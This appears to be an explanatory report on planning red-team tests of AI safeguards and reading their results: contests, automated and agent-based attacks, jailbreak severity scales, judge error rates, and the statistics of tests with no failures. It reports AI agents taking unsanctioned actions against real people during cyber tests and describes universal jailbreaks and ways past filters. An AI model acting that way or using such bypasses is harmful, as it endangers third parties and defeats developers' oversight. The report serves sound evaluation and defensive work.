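A team with an outsider's view has the same access as an ordinary customer. This is the most realistic test of what a stranger could do in the same amount of time, but it reveals little about what a stranger with more time would find. Nasr and colleagues distinguish outsiders who see only a model's final output from those who also see the scores it gave to possible outputs.

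Internal documents, such as a filter's design notes or the results of earlier tests, save the red team time. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for testing banks and other financial firms, explains why sharing them can also make a test more realistic. Real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law, while a red team has to keep to a schedule and obey the law. The firm can make up for this by giving the team information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time. According to the framework, firms that share more relevant information learn more from the test. If the team uses a document that no attacker in the threat model could get, it should report which findings depended on that document.

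The third option is to switch off safeguards one at a time, which shows how much each contributes. After holding a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that tests of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison. If the chatbot can't answer the 20 chemistry questions with its filter off, its failure to answer them with the filter on isn't evidence that the filter works.

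Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so UK AISI describes how to test the components separately and combine the results. The combined result can be wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. If two filters each stop 90% of attacks but miss the same ones, 10% of attacks will get past both, compared with 1% if the filters were independent. The team can't tell these cases apart from separate success rates, so it should also attack the system with every safeguard switched on.

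Deep access also creates risks. A study by the British defence think tank RUSI warned that outside evaluators' access could lead to leaks of intellectual property or give state-sponsored hackers a way in, as reported in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. One precaution is to limit who gets deep access. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan offers only guarded models in its public contests but sometimes uses unguarded models in private ones, where it vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

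### Choosing the version to attack

A developer may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), therefore recommends that developers report on each major way they offer a model instead of once per model. For example, a developer might relax some restrictions for vetted scientists and monitor their use more closely. A red team that attacked only the public chatbot would not learn whether the closer monitoring works.

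Commissioners also have to choose between testing a model and testing the product around it. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service, where the connections can cause failures that attacking the model alone won't find. Testing only the model can also make the product look easier to misuse than it is, because some safeguards operate outside the model, such as checks on who can open an account and monitoring after release. GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly leave these out.

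Testing the whole product takes more time and expertise, so a team with a fixed budget will examine each part less thoroughly. A reasonable compromise is to test the whole product in the form the most worrying attackers would use, and then spend any remaining time on the parts whose failure would do the most damage.

The contract should name the exact model version, the settings and the safeguards in place, and require the team to report any changes to them during the test. CSET describes a red-teaming result as a snapshot under specific conditions. If the developer updates the filter a week later, the old result may no longer apply.

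### Choosing the team and its budget

CSET points out that a company choosing a red team is predicting how its product will cause harm. A company that expects attacks from hackers will hire hackers, and may never find out what a disgruntled customer could do. Outside assessors can help, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says they can confirm a developer's claims, bring their own methods and add expertise the developer lacks. Its members have an interest in setting the terms of such assessments, and the Forum recommends them only "where appropriate".

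Outsiders are more useful if the developer can't prepare for their questions. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests or let them train models on any part of its evaluations. It reports only summary scores, so developers can't work out which tasks to improve on. Whoever commissions a red team can ask for similar terms, and should also make sure the team's next contract doesn't depend on a favorable result.

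*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes giving the red team at least the resources of the attackers it stands in for. This is a sensible minimum but may not be enough if there are many attackers. If 1,000 people each spend 40 hours trying to get past the chemistry filter, that is 40,000 hours, and only the most inventive or luckiest of them has to succeed. Five testers working full time for eight weeks have 1,600 hours, so they need to make up the difference with skill, inside information or automation.

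### Choosing how to search

Published defences that passed their authors' own tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them, as Nasr and colleagues showed with 12 recent ones. Whatever method the team uses, it should therefore be free to study the safeguard and change its approach. The main methods have different strengths:

| Way of searching | Coverage | Cost | Likely blind spots |
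|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Deep within their field | High per hour, and few people qualify | Weaknesses that have nothing to do with their field |
| Open contests and bounties | Many people with different ideas | Prizes, a platform and judging | Goals that earn little prize money, and systems too sensitive to show the public |
| Automated search | Very many variations on known ideas | Computing and expert set-up, then cheap to repeat | Ideas its designers didn't build in, and successes its scoring program doesn't recognise |
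| AI agents | Long attempts with many steps | Computing, supervision and containment | Subjects the model knows poorly, and tools it can't operate |

Domain experts can tell whether an answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, but they may be bad at getting dangerous answers out of a chatbot. According to Kahn, the best performer in Gray Swan's original public contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Whoever commissions a test of the chemistry filter could hire people who are good at getting past safeguards and have chemists assess the answers, provided the threat model includes attackers with that skill.

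Contests bring in far more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents were built on 22 models and placed in 44 simulated scenarios. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they got immediate feedback and could refine their attacks. AI systems judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

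More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly broke every model, which is good evidence that all of the models had holes under the contest's conditions. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the average participant made about 900 attempts, so the 3.4% figure is not the chance that a given attacker would get through.

The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. This leaves out the cost of the platform and judging, and the time of participants who won nothing. Part of the prize money was awarded for the number and speed of successes, which may have encouraged people to reuse a working attack instead of looking for a different hole. Bounties can avoid this by paying only for a specified kind of finding, as Anthropic has done with its own safeguards.

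A later contest had similar results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempted attacks by more than 400 people on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, though some models failed far more often than others.

A contest's result depends on who takes part. Gray Swan launched another contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, but its chief executive told Kahn that fewer people were now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. If nobody wins, the safeguard may be strong or the best attackers may have stayed away. Organisers can check whether the entrants were able to find a hole by including a positive control, a system known to have one.

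Automated search doesn't depend on volunteers, and a team can rerun it whenever the developer changes the safeguard. It worked well on image-recognition systems, where, according to Nasr and colleagues, simple programs that needed little computing broke defences far more effectively than people could. Language models have turned out to be more like ordinary computer systems, where people devise most new attacks. When Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025, automated attacks on language models were slow, needed a lot of computing and were often worse than those of expert humans. One well-known program sent the target 256,000 queries to produce one short attack. In a contest the researchers held with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of stored attacks succeeded in none.

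AI agents can plan and change course like people, and run in large numbers like other programs. Commissioners can ask how well a particular agent does on a test such as *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of 70 challenges in attacking AI systems. Each challenge contains a hidden flag that the agent has to find, so a program can check whether it succeeded.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared autonomous agents with teams of people and AI. On the hardest of the three challenges it analysed, all the agents understood the overall structure, but many failed to act on the details. A human-AI team got much further and solved the whole first part. On another challenge, the people on one team added nothing to the initial prompt, and their system did about as well as the autonomous agents. Some of the agents' trouble came from the set-up, which didn't give them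 the administrator rights that certain tools needed. AI models have improved quickly since that contest, so the gap may have closed. Agents still need the right tools and permissions, because one that can't run its tools may find no flaws for that reason alone.

Agents can also do harm during a test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reports that AI models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cyber tests. Gray Swan runs its contests in simulated environments, watches for agents trying to escape and requires a human to direct each agent. It bans participants who ignore a misbehaving agent. Anyone commissioning a test should ask for similar precautions before letting an agent attack anything connected to the internet.

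### A mature procedure: testing Europe's banks

The ECB's TIBER-EU scheme, short for threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming and first published in 2018, puts these choices into a fixed order. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), EU law now requires the banks that regulators select to undergo this kind of test at least every three years, unless the ECB changes the interval. TIBER-EU is not itself legally binding, but it explains how to meet the requirement.

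Preparation takes up to six months. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the bank's systems. The control team lists the functions the bank can't do without, such as processing payments. For each system that supports these functions, it sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers such as reaching a particular set of records. The bank's management approves the scope, and the control team hires a threat intelligence firm and a red team, both of which must normally come from outside the bank.

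The intelligence firm then spends about four to six weeks studying who might attack this bank, how they work and what they could learn about it from outside. The control team uses these findings to choose at least three attack scenarios, which together must cover disrupting a service, corrupting data and stealing confidential information. One scenario may involve an attack that no criminal is known to have tried.

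The red team turns the scenarios into a plan and attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. It can change its methods when it meets an obstacle, but the contract rules out bribing or threatening staff, which real criminals might do. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can test the defences further in. The red team has to record every leg-up in its report, because otherwise a reader might think it had got through the outer defences by itself. The control team can stop the attack at any time if it threatens real damage.

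After the attack, the control team tells the defenders about it. The red team writes up what it did, the defenders write up what they noticed, and the two groups go through the attack together step by step. They also discuss what the attackers could have done with more time. The bank then writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses and their causes.

The ECB says that a test won't result in a "pass or fail", and it describes the tests as snapshots, not comprehensive assessments. Without a pass mark, a bank has less reason to hide its weaknesses or ask for an easy test, but a supervisor can't tell from the result whether the bank is secure enough. At the end, the authority signs an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation records how many days the attack lasted, whether the bank used its own staff as testers, and which functions in scope went untested.

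## Reading a discovered failure

One repeatable success by the red team refutes the claim that a safeguard has no holes, because an attacker can skip the failed attempts and use the one that worked.

This holds only for claims that rule something out completely. Suppose a vendor promises that no more than one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. Even if the true rate is exactly that, a team that makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success, so a single success is weak evidence against the promise. The vendor of the chemistry filter claimed that no novice could answer more than two of 20 questions correctly. A tester who gets one correct answer has found a failure but hasn't refuted that claim.

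Even when a failure refutes the claim, the reader still has to find out how reliably it happens, whether the output would help a real attacker, whether the attacker in the threat model could have found the failure, and whether it is isolated or a sign of many others.

### What a single failure leaves open

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so someone other than the original tester should repeat the attack on the same version with the same settings. This also catches mistakes such as testing an old version or leaving a safeguard switched off. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, wants attacks recorded as code that outsiders can audit and run again.

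A few failed repeats don't show that the original result was a mistake. If an attack works one time in 20, five repeats will all fail 77% of the time, and a team needs 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it work again. The team should therefore report the number of repeats as well as the number of successes, and keep the full record of the original attempt.

A chatbot may also stop refusing but give wrong instructions, so an expert has to check the answer. But it is risky to assume that jailbroken models usually get things wrong. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on models of different strengths and measured how much performance fell on five benchmarks. The least capable model lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the most capable one, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The losses were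 larger on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks, and they might differ on real weapons questions. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a strong model much less useful.

A red team may find a hole that the attacker in the threat model could not have found, because the team knew more than the attacker would. If the team used a design document that no outsider could get, it can try again without the document, or the commissioner can ask a new tester who fits the threat model to look for the hole unaided.

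Finding an attack and using it may take very different skills, and Anthropic scores them separately in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. An expert might need three months to find an attack that a beginner could then copy in five minutes. The claim about novices and the chemistry filter could still be true after the expert's discovery, since no novice found the attack in 40 hours. It would become false once somebody published the attack, even though the filter hadn't changed. A threat model should therefore state whether attackers can learn from each other. The minimum standard in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing non-profit FAR.AI, accounts for this by including both known jailbreaks and "readily discoverable" ones.

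The team can check whether a failure is isolated by trying the same technique on requests it didn't use while developing the attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into three groups. Minor jailbreaks unlock only requests that are probably harmless and that the developer blocks out of caution. Narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. When a technique works on many requests, blocking one bad answer doesn't prevent the others.

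How a team searches can affect how broad a failure looks. FAR.AI tested how many of five dangerous domains each universal jailbreak worked in. Most jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, while a search guided by experts found many more that worked in three or more. A team that has run only an automated search should therefore be cautious about calling a weakness narrow.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

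When the output is text, a *judge*, either a person or a program, has to decide whether it counts as a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the request separately from the answer. An alarming request may get an answer that anyone could find in a textbook, and a grader who looks mainly at the request will rate that answer as more serious than it is.

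Small grading errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose five of a team's 1,000 attempts get past the safeguard. The judge catches all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless answers | about 20 | about 975 | 995 |
| Total | about 25 | about 975 | 1,000 |

If the true attack success rate is 0.5% and the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, the reported rate is about 2.5%, and about four in five of the reported successes are mistakes. A perfect safeguard would score 2% with the same judge, so the reader could hardly tell the two safeguards apart.

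*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the general formula for the expected reported rate, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. A team that knows both error rates can solve for α. But in the example, if the team believed the FPR was 1% when it was 2%, it would estimate a true rate of 1.5%, three times the actual rate. When failures are this rare, it is safer to have people read all 25 flagged answers.

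Automated judges can do much worse than this. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four AI models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that an automated judge flagged as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The researchers then tested four other automated judges on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, and found them only slightly better on average than a coin flip.

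That sample was unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every answer in it as harmful. The judges would probably have scored better if it had included obvious refusals. The study still shows that a flagged answer may be weak evidence of a failure, and that errors build up over many attempts. One attack method made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. That method ranked first in one comparison, but last after the researchers corrected for false positives.

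Using several judges helps, but has limits. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had a panel of five AI models check every answer that a first judge had flagged, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four agreed. The panel rejected between 6% and 85% of the flagged answers, depending on the campaign. The strictest panel member confirmed 20% of the 6,840 answers as harmful, and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. Since the panel saw only flagged answers, it could not recover any failures that the first judge had missed.

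Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with people. *AdversaBench* (2026), a method for confirming failures with several judges, warns that high agreement can also occur by chance when most answers get the same label. For example, two judges who each label a random 95% of answers as failures will agree about 90% of the time.

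Human graders need clear rules as well. When Franco read a small sample of confirmed failures, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational note, but most of these then supplied the requested content. A grader who read only the first lines would have marked them as safe. Graders should therefore read flagged answers to the end. They should also check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

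### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Buyers can now compare many models' results in a public ranking that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The ranking includes a test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. Giving every model the same test removes some of the problems with comparing success rates, but many published rates come from tests that differ in important ways.

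The simplest difference is the number of tries. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. One report could therefore give a success rate of 2% and another 87% for the same attack on the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens comparing such figures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

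The paper found a published comparison with this flaw. One attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first got the best of 392 answers to each request and the second got only one. With 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The researchers also gave a model 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, without a jailbreak. In one configuration, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

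False positives can accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, a model that gives 100 harmless answers to a request has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. A test that counts a request as broken after a single flag would give a very high attack success rate for a model that never failed.

Readers can't reliably calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one, because attempts are often not independent. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance of working on each attempt, or that two requests in 100 always work and the rest never do. After 100 attempts per request, the success rate would be 87% in the first case and still 2% in the second. CAISI's test of agents fell between these cases, as 25 attempts raised the rate only from 57% to 80%. Publishers can help by stating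 how many attempts a score covers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, describes its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break "within one attempt". To estimate what a persistent attacker could do, a reader also needs the results for each request.

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of the answers from each. On one system, the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers, so the reported attack success rate is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

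Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In one published case, a rule-based judge gave two models success rates of 24% and 40%, while an AI judge gave them 64% and 36%. Franco found that changing the number of votes required from a single panel of five judges could also reverse a ranking. When one vote was enough to count as a success, one model's rate was 10.4% and another's was 9.9%. When all five judges had to agree, the first model's rate fell to 1.4% and the second's only to 4.1%, so the model that had looked slightly worse now looked much better.

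The choice of harmful requests can also affect how models rank. In Franco's study, the target with the highest attack success rate overall had the lowest of the three in one of the ten harm categories, so a test with more requests from that category might have ranked the targets differently. Franco also tested one target months after the others and with a different attacking model, so part of the gap between that target and the others may come from the attacker.

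Some models also score well because they often don't reply. One of Franco's targets replied to 91% of the attempts and another to 56%. One type of attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against the first and 5.0% against the second. Counting only the attempts that got a reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. The 5.0% rate still benefits someone who only wants less harmful output, but it doesn't show that the second model is better at recognising harmful requests when it replies.

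Before concluding that one product is safer than another, a buyer should check that both were tested with the same requests, attackers, number of tries and success criteria. The buyer should also ask for the judge's error rates on each product.

### The missing baseline

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could do anything with it. Reports also rarely include a baseline of what the same motivated person could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine. If a chatbot reveals something that is on the first page of search results, the safeguard has failed but the attacker has gained very little.

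One proposal is to measure *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. This requires comparing performance on a task under at least three conditions: people using ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. The AI-only condition shows whether the people who had the AI's help contributed anything or just passed on its answer.

The uplift ratio is the score of people with AI divided by the score of people without it. If novices with a search engine answer four of the 20 chemistry questions correctly, and novices with the chatbot answer ten, the ratio is 2.5. If the search-engine group scores zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

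But an infinite ratio may be due to chance in a small study. One of the studies they reviewed had eight people in each condition. If one person in ten could do a task unaided, everyone in a group of eight would fail 43% of the time. The ratio also doesn't show the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 2% gives the same ratio as a rise from 40% to 80%. The published ratios they collected range from 0.94 to 2.5, and several are not statistically significant. They also criticize the small samples and missing control groups. Measuring uplift is the right idea, but there isn't much good evidence so far.

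Defenders of red-teaming can reply that finding holes and measuring harm are separate jobs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes some red-teaming as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure anything. A tester who gets a dummy bomb to the gate has shown that the checkpoint has a hole, and doesn't also have to show that a terrorist couldn't have attacked a train station instead. The airport can start repairs without waiting months for a study of the attacker's alternatives. Stopping once a hole is found can also be the responsible choice, because going further might mean producing working instructions for a weapon. Researchers who measure uplift face the same problem and use harmless substitute tasks, which may not predict performance on the real ones.

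I find this reply convincing as a defence of the search for holes, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves call red-teaming essential.

Showing that a model produced a particular output doesn't establish that the model makes an attack more likely, because that claim needs a baseline for how likely the attack is without the model.

Choosing the baseline is difficult, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls it an open question. Vaccaro and colleagues compare a model with search engines, documents and other existing resources. Anthropic also includes weaker AI models that are already widely available. This is realistic because attackers can use those models too, but if every developer's product has the same hole, each developer can say that its own product adds nothing. A report that gives both comparisons avoids this problem.

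### Rating severity

Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of what they find. The industry had no agreed severity scale in June 2026, when a dispute arose over a reported way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic then published its draft scale, and in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software flaws, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

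A developer has an interest in a low rating, and a tester may have an interest in a high one. The commissioner should therefore get both to agree on the scale before the test, and ask somebody else to apply it. These five questions cover most of what the scale needs:

| Question | Evidence to ask for | More serious if |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does the failure open up? | Results on requests the team didn't use to develop the attack | One technique works across a whole domain |
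| Reliability: how often does it work? | Successes out of a stated number of repeats | It works on the first or second try |
| Skill needed: who could find it, and who could use it? | The team's expertise and inside information, and a beginner's results with the finished attack | It is public, or a beginner can copy it |
| Gain over existing tools: what does the attacker get that they didn't have before? | An expert's check of the output, and a comparison with search engines and other AI models | It speeds up even experts |
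| Ease of repair: how soon can the developer fix it? | A proposed fix and a date for retesting it | No fix is likely soon |

A failure that gives the attacker nothing new isn't serious however reliable it is, so adding up the answers can mislead. Under Anthropic's draft, assessors therefore score the gain first and rate the failure 0 if there is none. Otherwise they add up the scores for gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery to reach a level from 1 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

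A jailbreak's severity rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would get a 0. A rating should therefore include its date and a list of the tools the assessors used for comparison.

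## Reading a result of no failures

When a red team finds no failures, the safeguard may be strong or the team may have missed a hole. If the team made many separate, similar attempts, it can calculate how often the safeguard could fail and still have a fair chance of passing the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. The chance of one clean trial is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For example, a safeguard that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure, and a 0.5% chance of getting through 50.

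After n trials with no failures, the team can bound the true failure rate p by finding the rate at which n clean trials would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, this is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) and e^(−3) is about 0.05. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/n an upper bound at 95% confidence.

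James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this rule of three in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. If a surgeon has operated on 100 patients and none has died, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%. The approximation is good enough for more than about 30 patients. With 30, it gives 10%, while the exact formula gives 9.5%.

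In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models. One widely used test consists of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and a result of no failures on it would lower the bound to 0.14%.

These figures assume that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, to about 1.1% for 520 clean trials.

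### How often a weak safeguard passes

A failure rate much lower than the 0.57% bound can still be unacceptable. A model that fails on one harmful request in 1,000 has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing the 520-request test. If people send that model 10,000 such requests a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

If a model fails once in 1,000 requests on average, testers need about 3,000 trials to cut the chance of seeing no failures to 5%. They need 299 if it fails once in 100. A failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials, so ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same 5% threshold takes about three million trials with no failures.

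Vendors often want to claim that a new version is safer than the old one, which is harder to show. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 0.5%. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 requests per version, they would miss it more than three times out of four.

### How far a clean result should move belief

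A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

For example, a buyer might fear that a model fails once in 1,000 requests and hope that it fails once in 2,000. The chance of 520 trials without a failure is 59% in the first case and 77% in the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. If the buyer thought the two cases equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher failure rate falls from 50% to 44%, which gives the buyer little reason to change a decision.

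The same test is much more informative if the two possible rates are one in 100 and one in 200. The chance of a clean result is then 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower, so the likelihood ratio is 0.073. A clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%.

The table gives Kaur's results for four failure rates. The last column shows how much 520 trials without a failure reduce the odds that the model has the row's failure rate rather than half that rate.

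| Failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | Clean trials needed to cut that chance to 5% | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 1.003 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur uses this to argue against both developers who present a clean result as proof of safety and critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless.

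How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then approve the model only if the test divides the odds that it is unsafe by at least 100. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, that takes 915 clean trials when the unsafe model's failure rate is one in 100, and about 92,000 when it is one in 10,000.

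Kaur also reports that when failures are common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In a test of 520 requests, the two are equally strong when the feared rate is about one in 750. This is correct because if a model fails once in 100 requests, testers should see about five failures in 520, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower. But the comparison is only about how often the model fails, and a clean test can't outweigh a hole that somebody has already found and can use again.

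The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change a reader's belief, but the reader still needs a belief to start from. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting conclusions. Two common choices for someone with no prior information lead to expected failure rates of 0.19% and 0.10% after 520 clean trials. The paper recommends using all the available information instead. For a new safeguard, that would include how often similar ones have failed their first serious test.

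It also warns against using the 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. For example, a filter with no failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of 3%, while one with ten failures in 1,000 has an upper bound of 1.7%. A buyer who compared only the bounds would choose the filter with ten known failures, even though the other may well be better and just needs more testing.

### What counts as one trial

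All of these calculations assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many requests by rewording a few originals, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction is to divide the number of requests by the *design effect*, which gives the approximate number of independent trials. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of related requests in a group and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

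With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 520 requests then give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur cautions that this shortcut is approximate and that a formal report should use a statistical model of the groups.

Testers can also inflate n by asking the same question several times. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were bad. It said only that about half of the responses (two or three of the five) were affected in one of the four cases, so the total could have been anything from five to 18. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters most to them, but a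 reader can't calculate it from these figures. Kaur looked through nine such publications from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials.

A skilled human attacker's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 probes, each based on the response to the last. A second trial requires a different person who starts over, knowing nothing about the first attempt. According to Kaur, the most likely way to misuse these formulas in the tester's favour is to count each probe as a separate trial.

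Suppose five novices each spend 40 hours attacking the chemistry filter, sending 100 requests apiece, and none of them succeeds. If the 500 requests were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.6%. If each novice counts as one trial, the exact formula gives 45%, so the test can't rule out that almost half of all such novices would get through. Bringing that bound down to 5% would take 59 such campaigns without a success.

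Even that might not be enough for a product with many attackers. If each novice has a 1% chance of success, five campaigns will all fail 95% of the time. But if 1,000 novices try, about ten of them should succeed.

A campaign can still provide far stronger evidence than a single request. If the team nearly always breaks weak systems and rarely breaks strong ones, its failure to break this one is evidence that it is strong. However, somebody has to measure those rates on a system known to have a hole.

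### Random inputs and chosen inputs

A larger problem is that the bound only covers inputs drawn the way the test drew them, even when the independent trials are counted correctly. A filter might fail only when a request contains one odd string of characters, which turns up in one in a million random test requests. A test of 3,000 random requests would almost certainly find no failures, and the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate on such requests below 0.1%. But an attacker who discovered the string could put it in every request and succeed every time.

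Kaur gives the general argument. Let Q be the distribution of requests in the test, P the distribution of requests after release, and A the set of requests on which the safeguard fails. A test of n requests with no failures gives an upper bound of about 3/n on Q(A), the chance that a test request falls in A. But P(A) could still be close to 1, since people may mostly send requests that the test rarely included. Without an assumption that links P to Q, the result puts no upper bound on the failure rate after release.

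One such assumption is that no request is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the test. P(A) could then be at most ten times Q(A), and 520 trials without a failure would put the failure rate in use below 5.7%. This assumption might be reasonable for ordinary customers if the testers drew their requests from real conversations, but not for attackers, who are looking for A. Once they find a request that works, they may send it thousands of times more often than any random test would.

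Existing tests don't resemble ordinary use very closely either. Kaur used two automated measures of similarity to compare two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Requests within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Designers want adversarial tests to resemble attacks, not ordinary conversations, so this isn't necessarily a flaw. But Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with.

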